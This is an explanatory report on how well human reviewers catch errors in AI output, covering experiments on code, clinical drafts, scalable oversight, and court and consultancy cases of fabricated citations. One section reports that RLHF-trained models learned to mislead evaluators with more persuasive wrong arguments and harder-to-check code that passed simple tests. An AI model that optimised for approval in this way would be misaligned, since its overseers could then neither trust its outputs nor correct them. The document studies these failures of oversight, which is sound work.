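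Sending a reviewer's least confident verdicts to a second reviewer works no better than choosing verdicts at random when confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Suppose a reviewer is right 54% of the time at every level of confidence, so that 460 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong. The 200 least confident verdicts will contain about 92 errors, and the other 368 or so will stay among the 800 verdicts that nobody checks again. A random choice would work better for a reviewer like Milička and colleagues' participants without feedback, whose unsure verdicts were more accurate than their confident ones.

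Overconfidence causes a different problem when reviewers escalate every verdict below a fixed confidence threshold, such as 70%. If a new model makes reviewers less accurate but no less confident, they escalate the same number of cases. Managers who watch that number will see no sign of trouble, even though more of the accepted verdicts are wrong.

An "unsure" button catches few errors if people rarely use it. Tan and colleagues' participants chose "unsure" for 146 of their 2,720 answers, or 5.4%. About 900 of the other answers were wrong, and even a perfect second reviewer who saw only the unsure cases would have caught none of these errors. Accepting only verdicts given with complete certainty would have been safer, but 18% of those were also wrong.

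People can also be quite sure of a wrong verdict in a live conversation. In the 2024 Turing test by Jones and Bergen, interrogators who wrongly decided that GPT-4 was human were 73% confident on average. A rule that sent only verdicts with less than 70% confidence for further review would have missed many of these mistakes.

The second reviewer also has to be more accurate than the first, or have better evidence. If the second reviewer in the example above is also right only 54% of the time, about 92 of the 200 verdicts will still be wrong.

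An AI model's confidence is not always a better guide to accuracy than a person's. Meng and colleagues gave the fake-review task to seven language models from early 2025. The models were about 86% confident on average, but none was right more than half the time. On Tan and colleagues' images, GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but 29% at level 7. Newer models have done better on portraits. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and it was 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

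In both people and models, high confidence on one kind of material is a poor guide to accuracy on another. An organisation that sends only doubtful cases for a second review can test this rule by also checking a random sample of confident verdicts against a reliable source. If the confident verdicts are wrong as often as the doubtful ones, confidence is not a useful way to choose which cases to review again.

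## If people cannot recognise AI work, can they still notice that it is wrong?

People can often notice that AI work is wrong, provided they know the subject or have something to check the work against. In the few experiments that measured both abilities, people were much better at judging whether AI output was true than whether AI had made it.

People often draw conclusions about oversight from the detection studies without arguing for the step. In full, the argument would be:

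1. People cannot tell AI work from human work.
2. Reviewers notice faults using the same cues that people use to recognise AI work.
3. Therefore, reviewers will miss faults in AI work.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because a cue that doesn't help people recognise AI work can still be excellent for finding faults. Suppose 10% of an office's AI reports and 10% of its human ones are faulty, and half of the faulty reports in each group contain a table whose figures don't add up. Such tables then appear in 5% of each group, so finding one doesn't help a reader tell whether AI wrote the report, but it does prove that the report contains an error. The word "delve", by contrast, might be common in AI reports and rare in human ones, but no more common in wrong AI reports than in right ones.

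A person can therefore be able to spot an error without being able to tell whether AI produced the work, or the reverse. A mathematician may not know whether a colleague or a language model wrote a proof, yet find that its fourth step relies on an unproven assumption. An editor may recognise AI prose from the first paragraph and still miss that it gives a country's population as 48 million instead of 84 million, because swapping two digits doesn't change the style.

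### Which cues do reviewers use?

Most untrained readers and some specialists can't recognise AI work. In *Confidence without consensus?*, urologists distinguished AI-written abstracts from human ones with 49.3% accuracy. But Russell and colleagues showed that people who often use language models for writing can recognise AI work.

People partly rely on the same cues to spot AI writing and to spot errors. Some reviewers treat good writing as a sign of good work, and Ramos notes that evaluators of application statements and academic manuscripts often mistook AI-written documents for human ones and also thought them better. A language model can write smoothly whether or not its facts are right, so reviewers who rely on polish are likely to miss both the AI authorship and the errors.

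Specialists can also use the content of a text to judge who wrote it. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists tried to pick out the expert's summary from a set that included summaries by three language models. They were right in 32 of 50 cases (64%), where guessing would give about 25%. Only those who chose correctly mentioned correctness or AI mistakes among their reasons. Here the cues to authorship and to errors overlapped, but the specialists used errors to work out who had written the summary and didn't need to recognise the author first.

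In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, three surgeons mistook AI text for human writing in 26.7% of cases. They still found that only one of the AI-written articles met their quality requirements, and poor referencing was a main reason. Three judges are too few to generalise from, and they may have marked an article down because they suspected AI had written it.

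### People who judged both origin and truth

Better evidence comes from experiments in which the same people judged both who made an item and whether it was true. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people tweets on 11 subjects, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Twitter users wrote half of the 220 tweets and GPT-3 wrote the other half, and half the tweets in each group contained false information.

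In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked similar questions about news texts. Their 504 participants made 2,438 judgements, mostly of texts written by models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. The table shows how often people in the two experiments called an item AI-made and how often they called it false.

| Item | Called AI-made | Called false |
|---|---|---|
| True tweet by a person | 33% | 28% |
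| True tweet by GPT-3 | 34% | 16% |
| False tweet by a person | 40% | 92% |
| False tweet by GPT-3 | 40% | 89% |
| True news text by AI | 44.6% | 34.2% |
| False news text by AI | 58.6% | 75.1% |

Participants in a study by Spitale and colleagues could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones, but they were good at telling false tweets from true ones. They labelled about 37% of GPT-3's tweets and 37% of the human ones as AI, which gives a discriminability (d′) of zero. When the same people judged whether the same tweets were true or false, their d′ was about 2.1.

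People were also slightly more likely to say "AI" when a tweet was false, whether a person or an AI had written it. Their answers were therefore weakly related to whether the tweet was true, and almost unrelated to who had written it. Similarly, people judged AI-written news texts to be machine-made more often when the texts were false. Some readers may have treated a false claim as a sign of AI, as the headache specialists did, or the false texts may have had a more artificial style.

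For the AI-made news texts, d′ for truth was about 1.1, close to reviewer A's in the earlier examples. *Interrupting the Chain* does not give matching figures for human-written news, so its 44.6% and 58.6% don't measure how well people told AI texts from human ones.

Spitale and colleagues' result probably overstates how well people detect errors in general. Many of the false tweets repeated well-known myths, and the researchers kept only tweets that two of them had independently classified the same way. Most participants would already have known that the Earth isn't flat, but a reviewer checking an unfamiliar dosage or legal citation has no such prior knowledge to rely on.

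The participants seem to have noticed the difference between the two tasks. On a five-point scale, their confidence in recognising disinformation rose from 3.05 before the test to 3.49 after it, although they had not yet seen their results. Their confidence in recognising AI text fell from 2.69 to 1.70.

### How far the news experiments can be trusted

*Can Humans Tell?*, the earlier study in which source ratings stayed near the midpoint for all six models, used the same online platform. Loth and colleagues also asked its 1,054 participants to rate truth separately from source, so that an accurate AI-written story would not count as fake news. But the study included few human-written texts and does not report accuracy separately for true and false texts, so the evidence that people could judge truth comes from *Interrupting the Chain*.

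The two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, because both cite the same archived dataset. Another reason for caution is that *Can Humans Tell?*, with 1,054 participants, reports exactly the same two correlations as an even earlier paper from the platform with 154, *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026). In both, familiarity with fake news correlated at 0.35 with accuracy about source and 0.29 with accuracy about truth. In *Interrupting the Chain*, the correlations with accuracy were below 0.12, so it is doubtful that familiarity with fake news improves either ability.

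Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. *Can Humans Tell?* states that each participant judged between 5 and 87 texts, which would require at least 5,270 judgements, but it reports only 2,318. *Interrupting the Chain* reports that people recognised 58.4% of AI content overall, but its separate figures for true and false texts make that possible only if nearly all the AI texts were false. Its scoring rule also appears to count the midpoint of each slider as "machine" or "fake", although the midpoint meant "no choice". If some people left the sliders untouched, this would have inflated the share of false texts they seemed to catch.

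These problems make the exact percentages unreliable. But people were much better at judging whether AI texts were true than at recognising that AI had written them, and this held for both true and false texts. Spitale and colleagues found the same ordering with different people and material. Both experiments used models that are old by late-2026 standards, so neither shows how well people would notice errors made by current models.

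### Does the ability to judge truth wear out?

*Can Humans Tell?* reports that people's accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when they increasingly answered "fake". In *Interrupting the Chain*, accuracy at detecting fake news declined earlier, from 71.2% on a participant's first ten texts to 60.9% on texts 21 to 30, while recognition of AI authorship stayed at about 56%.

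If judging truth takes more effort than guessing authorship, tiredness could affect it more. An accuracy of 56% is also already close to chance. A reviewer working through a long queue could therefore lose the ability to judge truth, which is the more useful of the two.

The evidence for such fatigue is weak, though. Participants averaged about two judgements each in one paper and five in the other, so few can have reached a thirtieth text, and those who did may have differed from those who stopped early. The two accounts are also hard to reconcile. People who increasingly answer "fake" should catch more of the fake texts, so their accuracy would fall only because they also rejected more true ones. *Interrupting the Chain* describes the decline it reports as exploratory.

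### Does suspecting AI make people more critical?

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that students who suspected a text was written by AI were more sceptical of it. The study gave each of 99 Polish students one of three conversations about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4. One was accurate. Another made unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain". The third described invented processes, such as electromagnetic fields from muscles that realign nerve pathways.

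On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the credibility of the accurate conversation at 5.30 on average, and the other two at 3.73 and 3.36. Across all three conversations, students who thought AI was involved gave an average of 4.11, compared with 4.18 among those who thought both speakers were human. Suspecting AI therefore didn't make students more sceptical overall, but these combined averages can't show whether it helped them separate accurate claims from false ones.

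Students with more intellectual humility, the awareness that one's own views may be wrong, gave the pseudoscientific conversations lower ratings but were no better at recognising AI. The finding is tentative because the study had only 33 students and one conversation per condition.

Noticing a problem also didn't clearly change what students said they would do. They were not significantly less willing to share the pseudoscientific conversations than the accurate one. A reviewer with the same attitude might doubt a document but still approve it.

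### Knowing the subject is sometimes not enough

Familiarity with a subject doesn't always help people catch fabrications. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025), 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries rated 20 articles about South Africa. Ten were real, and the other ten were copies in which GPT-4o had inserted disinformation while keeping the tone and length. South Africans relied more on their knowledge of the content, while the others relied more on grammar and structure.

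Schlippe and colleagues report that the South Africans were better at judging true articles and worse at judging fake ones. Converting the results back into average ratings, from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true), gives a simpler explanation, which is that the South Africans rated both kinds of article higher.

| Readers | True articles | Fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
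| Other nationalities | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Neither group rated the true articles higher than the fake ones. South Africans were more willing to believe both kinds, which is a difference in response bias.

In one fake article, unnamed government insiders suggested that a police commissioner had accused senior officials because of a grudge over a missed appointment. Someone who follows South African politics might find this plausible, but they couldn't tell from general knowledge whether any insider said it. Reviewers need to know about the specific claim or have a way to check it. These readers had neither, and they were as bad at judging truth as most people are at recognising AI.

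### When the reviewer waits for something odd

The argument from provenance to error detection is strongest when reviewers check an item only if it looks strange. For such a reviewer,

catch rate = share of faulty items that get checked × share of those faults that the check finds

Suppose a reviewer checks only the items that look odd. If 20% of faulty items look odd and a careful check finds 90% of the faults, the reviewer catches 18% of the faulty items. A perfect check would raise that only to 20%. As AI output loses its visible oddities, fewer faulty items prompt a check, so the reviewer has fewer chances to use their expertise. A reviewer who checked every item would catch 90% of the faulty ones, even if none looked odd.

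Specialists can easily miss something they aren't looking for. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues of 17 radiologists from six countries. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (2026), the radiologists first assessed and diagnosed 154 X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had generated half of them. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven of the 17 reported AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were fake, they told real from fake with about 75% accuracy.

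Those figures measure different things, since one counts radiologists and the other counts verdicts on images. But the later accuracy shows that the images contained usable clues that most of the radiologists had not reported during ordinary diagnosis. They still diagnosed real and fake images equally well, with about 92% accuracy on both, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*.

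However, correctly diagnosing a fracture in a fake X-ray doesn't protect anyone, because, as Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* points out, the image does not show the patient's body. When an item is used as evidence that something happened, the reviewer also has to verify where it came from. A reviewer who fails to recognise a fabricated X-ray, receipt or photograph of a damaged car has therefore missed an error.

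The argument is much weaker when a reviewer can test a claim directly. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians judged summaries of simulated patient records. One AI-written summary stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. This is a common reason to raise a dose, so the sentence looks plausible. But a clinician who checked the full record found that the patient had tolerated the starting dose and had not yet had the repeat blood test.

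The clinician needed the record to find this error, and knowing who wrote the summary would not have been enough. Cases like this show that reviewers can catch plausible errors, but not how many they miss.

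## How often do reviewers catch errors planted in AI output?

In controlled experiments, reviewers have usually caught fewer than half of the silent errors in AI output. In some experiments the researchers planted the errors, and in others they used a model's own errors after establishing the right answers.

### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and had a silent defect in two. This defective code broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

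Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, a catch rate of 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that extra time may have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of checking for longer.

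Most of the people who missed a defect had checked something. Participants did more than run the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. They examined a risk related to the requirements in 40 tasks, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, and understood that evidence in 30. The biggest drop, from 65 to 40, came from people who checked without deciding what might be wrong. For instance, they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code.

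In one task, the agent had to write a program that adds up members' charges and subtracts their refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Testing the program with a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect, but a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed that defect in 9 of 12 attempts and another in only 1 of 12. In the harder task, the program was supposed to merge only overlapping classes in a timetable, but one wrong comparison sign made it merge back-to-back classes too. The overall catch rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. Participants' average confidence was above 4 out of 5 on both of these tasks.

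Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

A visible failure may have made participants check the next task more carefully. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but the 9% comes from only six people.

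The 9% rate is also too low to be explained by a fading effect alone. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round of tasks fixed 39% of the silent defects. If a failure only made people more careful for a short time, their catch rate should have returned to about that level. Either the correct task made them unusually trusting or chance exaggerated the drop.

After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been right. Their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. They chose more relevant checks and interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

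Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often people altered correct code by mistake, so their results give a catch rate but no d′. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, provide both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition that a program's result must meet. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions, and the errors were the models' own.

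The programmers flagged 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.3, so they had some ability to tell the two apart but leaned towards accepting both. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Unlike in the coding-agent experiment, more experienced programmers were no more accurate.

The results varied widely between programs, as three examples show:

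| What the program does | Wrong assertion flagged | Correct assertion flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tests numbers against three conditions | 75% | 18% |
| Lists the items that two lists share | 10% | 8% |
| Matches brackets | 82% | 82% |

The programmers caught the wrong assertion about brackets far more often than the one about lists, but in both cases they could barely tell the wrong assertion from the correct one. They tended to doubt both assertions about brackets and trust both assertions about lists. The percentages are rough because only about 14 people on average judged each assertion.

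The program in the top row was easier to check because its description listed the conditions, and the wrong assertion left one out. In a follow-up study, ten programmers described their reasoning aloud. They could spot the omission by comparing the assertion with the description, condition by condition. When they relied partly or wholly on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

### Doctors editing AI-drafted messages

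Doctors also missed most of the errors in a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

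At most 35% of the doctors caught any given error. Five of the 20 noticed the ketoacidosis, and only one doctor corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four doctors must have edited each draft and left the error in. Their edits were therefore not proof of careful review.

Biro and colleagues suggest automation bias as one cause. After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. But Medical Economics mentions no comparison group of doctors who answered the same messages without a draft, so it is unclear from the reported figures how many of the errors the doctors would have avoided by writing the replies themselves. Some doctors might have overlooked the ketoacidosis even without a draft.

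Human review can work much better when the reviewer knows what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-assisted clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician can compare such a note with a conversation they took part in, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. Errors were also common, so reviewers had good reason to look for them.

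According to the same review, omissions may be harder to notice than false statements because the reader has to think of something that isn't there. The general advice in the reply about the stomach bug could have been sound, but the reply omitted that the child might need urgent care.

### Evaluators who know the model is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people who knew that an AI model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The study is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Both experiments used difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

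In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. For each question, they gave an initial answer, questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer.

Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants got that question right, a catch rate of 37.5%. Twenty of those successes did not come from good checking, because the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants found contradictions in the model's replies or pieced together the answer from them.

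Judging from the overall accuracy, participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They corrected 72 wrong answers but rejected about 100 right ones, so they scored below the model. Their d′ for telling its right answers from its wrong ones was about 0.6, about the same as for Kaufman and Murali's programmers.

Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, but their overall improvement was not significantly larger.

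The second experiment gave people more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then did about 20 minutes of online research without AI. Their answers were correct about 74% of the time. Some also received research questions that GPT-4 suggested for checking its answer, but these did not improve their accuracy.

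On average, participants' own research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can come with many true statements, and someone who confirms four of them may trust the conclusion more, even though it depends on a fifth statement that is false.

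The researchers offered later participants $15 for each right answer, but the effect remained. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. This shows that some people could find the right answers with ordinary research, but not that people do better without AI, because the group was too small and its members were not randomly assigned.

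An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

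This pattern suggests a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. If the human and the model can each answer questions the other can't, together they can beat either one alone, even if the human can't spot the model's mistakes. The advantage shrinks as the model becomes able to answer questions that only the human could answer before.

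The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern also didn't appear in the reading comprehension part of the experiment. Knowledge that the model lacked probably explains some of the earlier success, but not necessarily all of it.

This account fits a broader analysis of 106 experiments that Recchia and colleagues cite. In that analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own.

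### What happens when developers train a model for approval

A model's training can also affect how easily people notice its errors. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the original model to get high predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, RLHF can reward both.

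Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for each answer, and the other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The table shows how many wrong outputs they rejected before and after the models' training.

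| Task | Caught before training | Caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings learned from similar tasks | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, with ratings learned from general chatbot use | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their output. The evaluators put in no less effort, using the full three minutes for each question and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than from the untrained one.

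After training, the errors were harder to see. The question-answering model's output had sometimes supported one answer and then switched to the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence for its wrong answers, such as statistics, was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

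*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages so short that the model answering the questions couldn't have worked out the answers to about 86% to 88% of them. The model that scored the answers never saw the passages. Neither model could therefore learn much about which answers were correct, though the one answering could still learn to sound convincing.

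Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two question-answering setups, using the full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not have people judge the answers again or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training does so.

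Their criticism does not change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were more persuasive. But the time limit also mattered. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Evaluators had three minutes, which was enough to search a passage for evidence but not to read it all.

### How a better model can lower the catch rate

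A better model can make fewer errors while reviewers catch a smaller share of them. The number that get through is

missed faults = outputs × share faulty × (1 − catch rate)

so a falling catch rate cancels some of the benefit of a better model. It can fall because the remaining faults are rarer, subtler or better presented, or because the model's past success leads people to check less.

The evidence on how rarity affects detection comes mainly from research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) reports a test in breast-cancer screening. The researchers added known cases to the normal workload of a 14-radiologist practice, where about 1% of the scans then showed cancer. The radiologists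 missed a larger share of cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancers were common.

Signal detection theory shows how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose reviewer A from the earlier examples catches 70% of the faults when 5% of outputs are faulty, and treats a missed fault as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a better model reduces the share of faulty outputs to 1%, A's best threshold (c) rises from zero to about 1.6, and at that threshold A catches only about 15% of the faults.

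Per 1,000 outputs, A would miss 15 of the old model's 50 faults and about 8 or 9 of the new model's 10. The new model makes one-fifth as many faults, but more than half as many get past A. Changing the threshold is still sensible, because A also raises far fewer false alarms. Real reviewers may adjust their thresholds more or less than A does.

None of the experiments with AI output described here varied the share of faulty items to test this effect. In all of them, faults were much more common than they would be in a reliable system's output.

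| Experiment | Share of outputs that were faulty | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 67%, half of them silent | 39% of silent defects |
| Kaufman and Murali | About 50% | 49% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 25% | 37.5% |
| Biro and colleagues, as reported by Medical Economics | 22% | At most 35% for each error |

If the low-prevalence effect applies to AI output, reviewers in ordinary work may catch an even smaller share of faults than these figures suggest. The tasks and reviewers in the table differed too much for a comparison to confirm the effect.

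There is more direct evidence that subtler errors are harder to catch. The silent defects in the coding-agent experiment all passed the same kind of automatic check, but some were much harder to find than others. The claim that better models leave behind subtler faults is still an inference, but a reasonable one, because developers can most easily remove the faults that they or their tests notice.

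Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious faults and 20% of subtle ones, and an old model makes 50 of each. They catch 55% of its 100 faults and miss 45. If a new model makes 5 obvious faults and 25 subtle ones, they catch only 32%, although they spot each kind as well as before. They now miss about 20 faults instead of 45, even though their overall catch rate has fallen.

Kaufman and Murali tested how presentation affects people's checking of AI output by adding plain-English explanations to some assertions. Programmers were less accurate when the explanation left out part of what the assertion required than when it was exact. They were also more confident with an incomplete explanation than with none (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5). Exact explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over having no explanation. The evidence that incomplete explanations reduced accuracy was only moderately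 strong (p = 0.037), and the experiment used old models, so it doesn't show how people respond to the explanations that current models write.

Researchers have long cited past success as one reason people miss errors. Studies of aviation and other automated systems found that people monitor reliable equipment less closely, which is called automation complacency. It is closely related to automation bias, since someone who expects the machine to be right has little reason to look for other evidence. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts in their exercise may have made the doctors less watchful, but they did not test this by varying the number of sound drafts.

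Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom described the same habit. One checked a system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing well. The fall from 50% to 9% after a single correct task also suggests this effect, but it is weak evidence based on small numbers. The effect of past success is therefore better established for older kinds of automation than for generative AI.

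## What fabricated material has passed human review in practice?

Lawyers, prosecutors, judges, consultants and peer reviewers have all let through material that an AI model invented. Most of the documented cases involve citations to court decisions, books or papers that don't exist. A reviewer can expose such a citation in about a minute by looking it up, so these cases mostly show that nobody checked. In the experiments on AI errors, many participants did check and still missed the errors.

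### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other invented content. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025) and 2,334 in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

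On 10 October, Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 American cases out of 2,184, or about two-thirds. But Charlotin's coverage is strongest in the United States because court information is easier to get there, so the share doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a British tracker of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October.

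Two English judgments from the second half of 2026 show how several people failed to spot invented cases. Both involve the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales. In July, Mr Justice Sweeting (2026) dismissed appeals by two people facing extradition in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*. They could be extradited only for a sentence of at least four months, and a real House of Lords decision, *Pilecki v Poland*, allowed courts to apply that minimum to the total sentence for several offences. The appeals depended on whether *Pilecki* still applied.

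The CPS cited two non-existent cases to show that courts had continued to follow *Pilecki*, the Law Gazette reports. That point was central to the appeals, and an extradition lawyer would have found it believable. A junior barrister then copied both citations into another document. The citations were also in the papers when a different judge gave permission to appeal in September 2025, and nobody identified them as fake, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026). By then, at least three people had missed the errors: the CPS author, the barrister and the judge. The errors were found before the full hearing in February 2026.

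In October, the High Court ruled on a Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decision to continue prosecuting a child. The written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*, which does not exist. A senior prosecutor compiled the record on 21 April 2026, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The article also cites a Guardian report that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

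The invented case stayed in the file for more than five months. The CPS disclosed the record to the child's lawyers on 7 October. They found the problem, and the prosecutor signed a statement explaining it on 15 October. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the court called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. The child's lawyers had a strong reason to look up the authorities used against their client, whereas a manager confirming a colleague's decision could assume that the colleague had already done so. The lawyers may therefore have found the fabrication without being any better than the prosecutors at spotting one.

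American courts have also continued to find invented citations. In September 2026, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute after finding fictitious citations and holdings in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a system for enforcing the obligations of people on welfare. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams, none of which exist. Emails released by DEWR (2025) show that the department learned of the problem seven weeks later, on 22 August, from a journalist whom a welfare academic had contacted. Burton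 Crawford confirmed that she had not written the books.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025). Near the end of the project, the team gave AI tools its draft citations and a complete source list, and asked them to complete the citations in the required style. The tools included ChatGPT and Deloitte's own platform, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The task looked clerical, and a reviewer who checked only the formatting would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the finished citations with the original list should have revealed any sources the tools had added.

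It is unclear how carefully anyone checked. Deloitte wrote in its letter that staff reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. In a later apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements can be true if staff did a lighter review than the firm's rules required, so the case may be partly a failure by people who did check. The department also accepted the report, though neither organisation stated in its letters how many people read it.

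People found more errors once they had a reason to look. According to further emails from DEWR (2025), the journalist asked about the report's court citations five days after the first enquiry, and Deloitte's own second review found other inaccurate AI output. The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587 and replaced the report in September. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". An Australian Financial Review article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, says the new version dropped a dozen references to two non-existent works attributed to Burton Crawford. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune on fabricated research in another Deloitte report, written for a government in Canada.

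### Invented references in accepted papers

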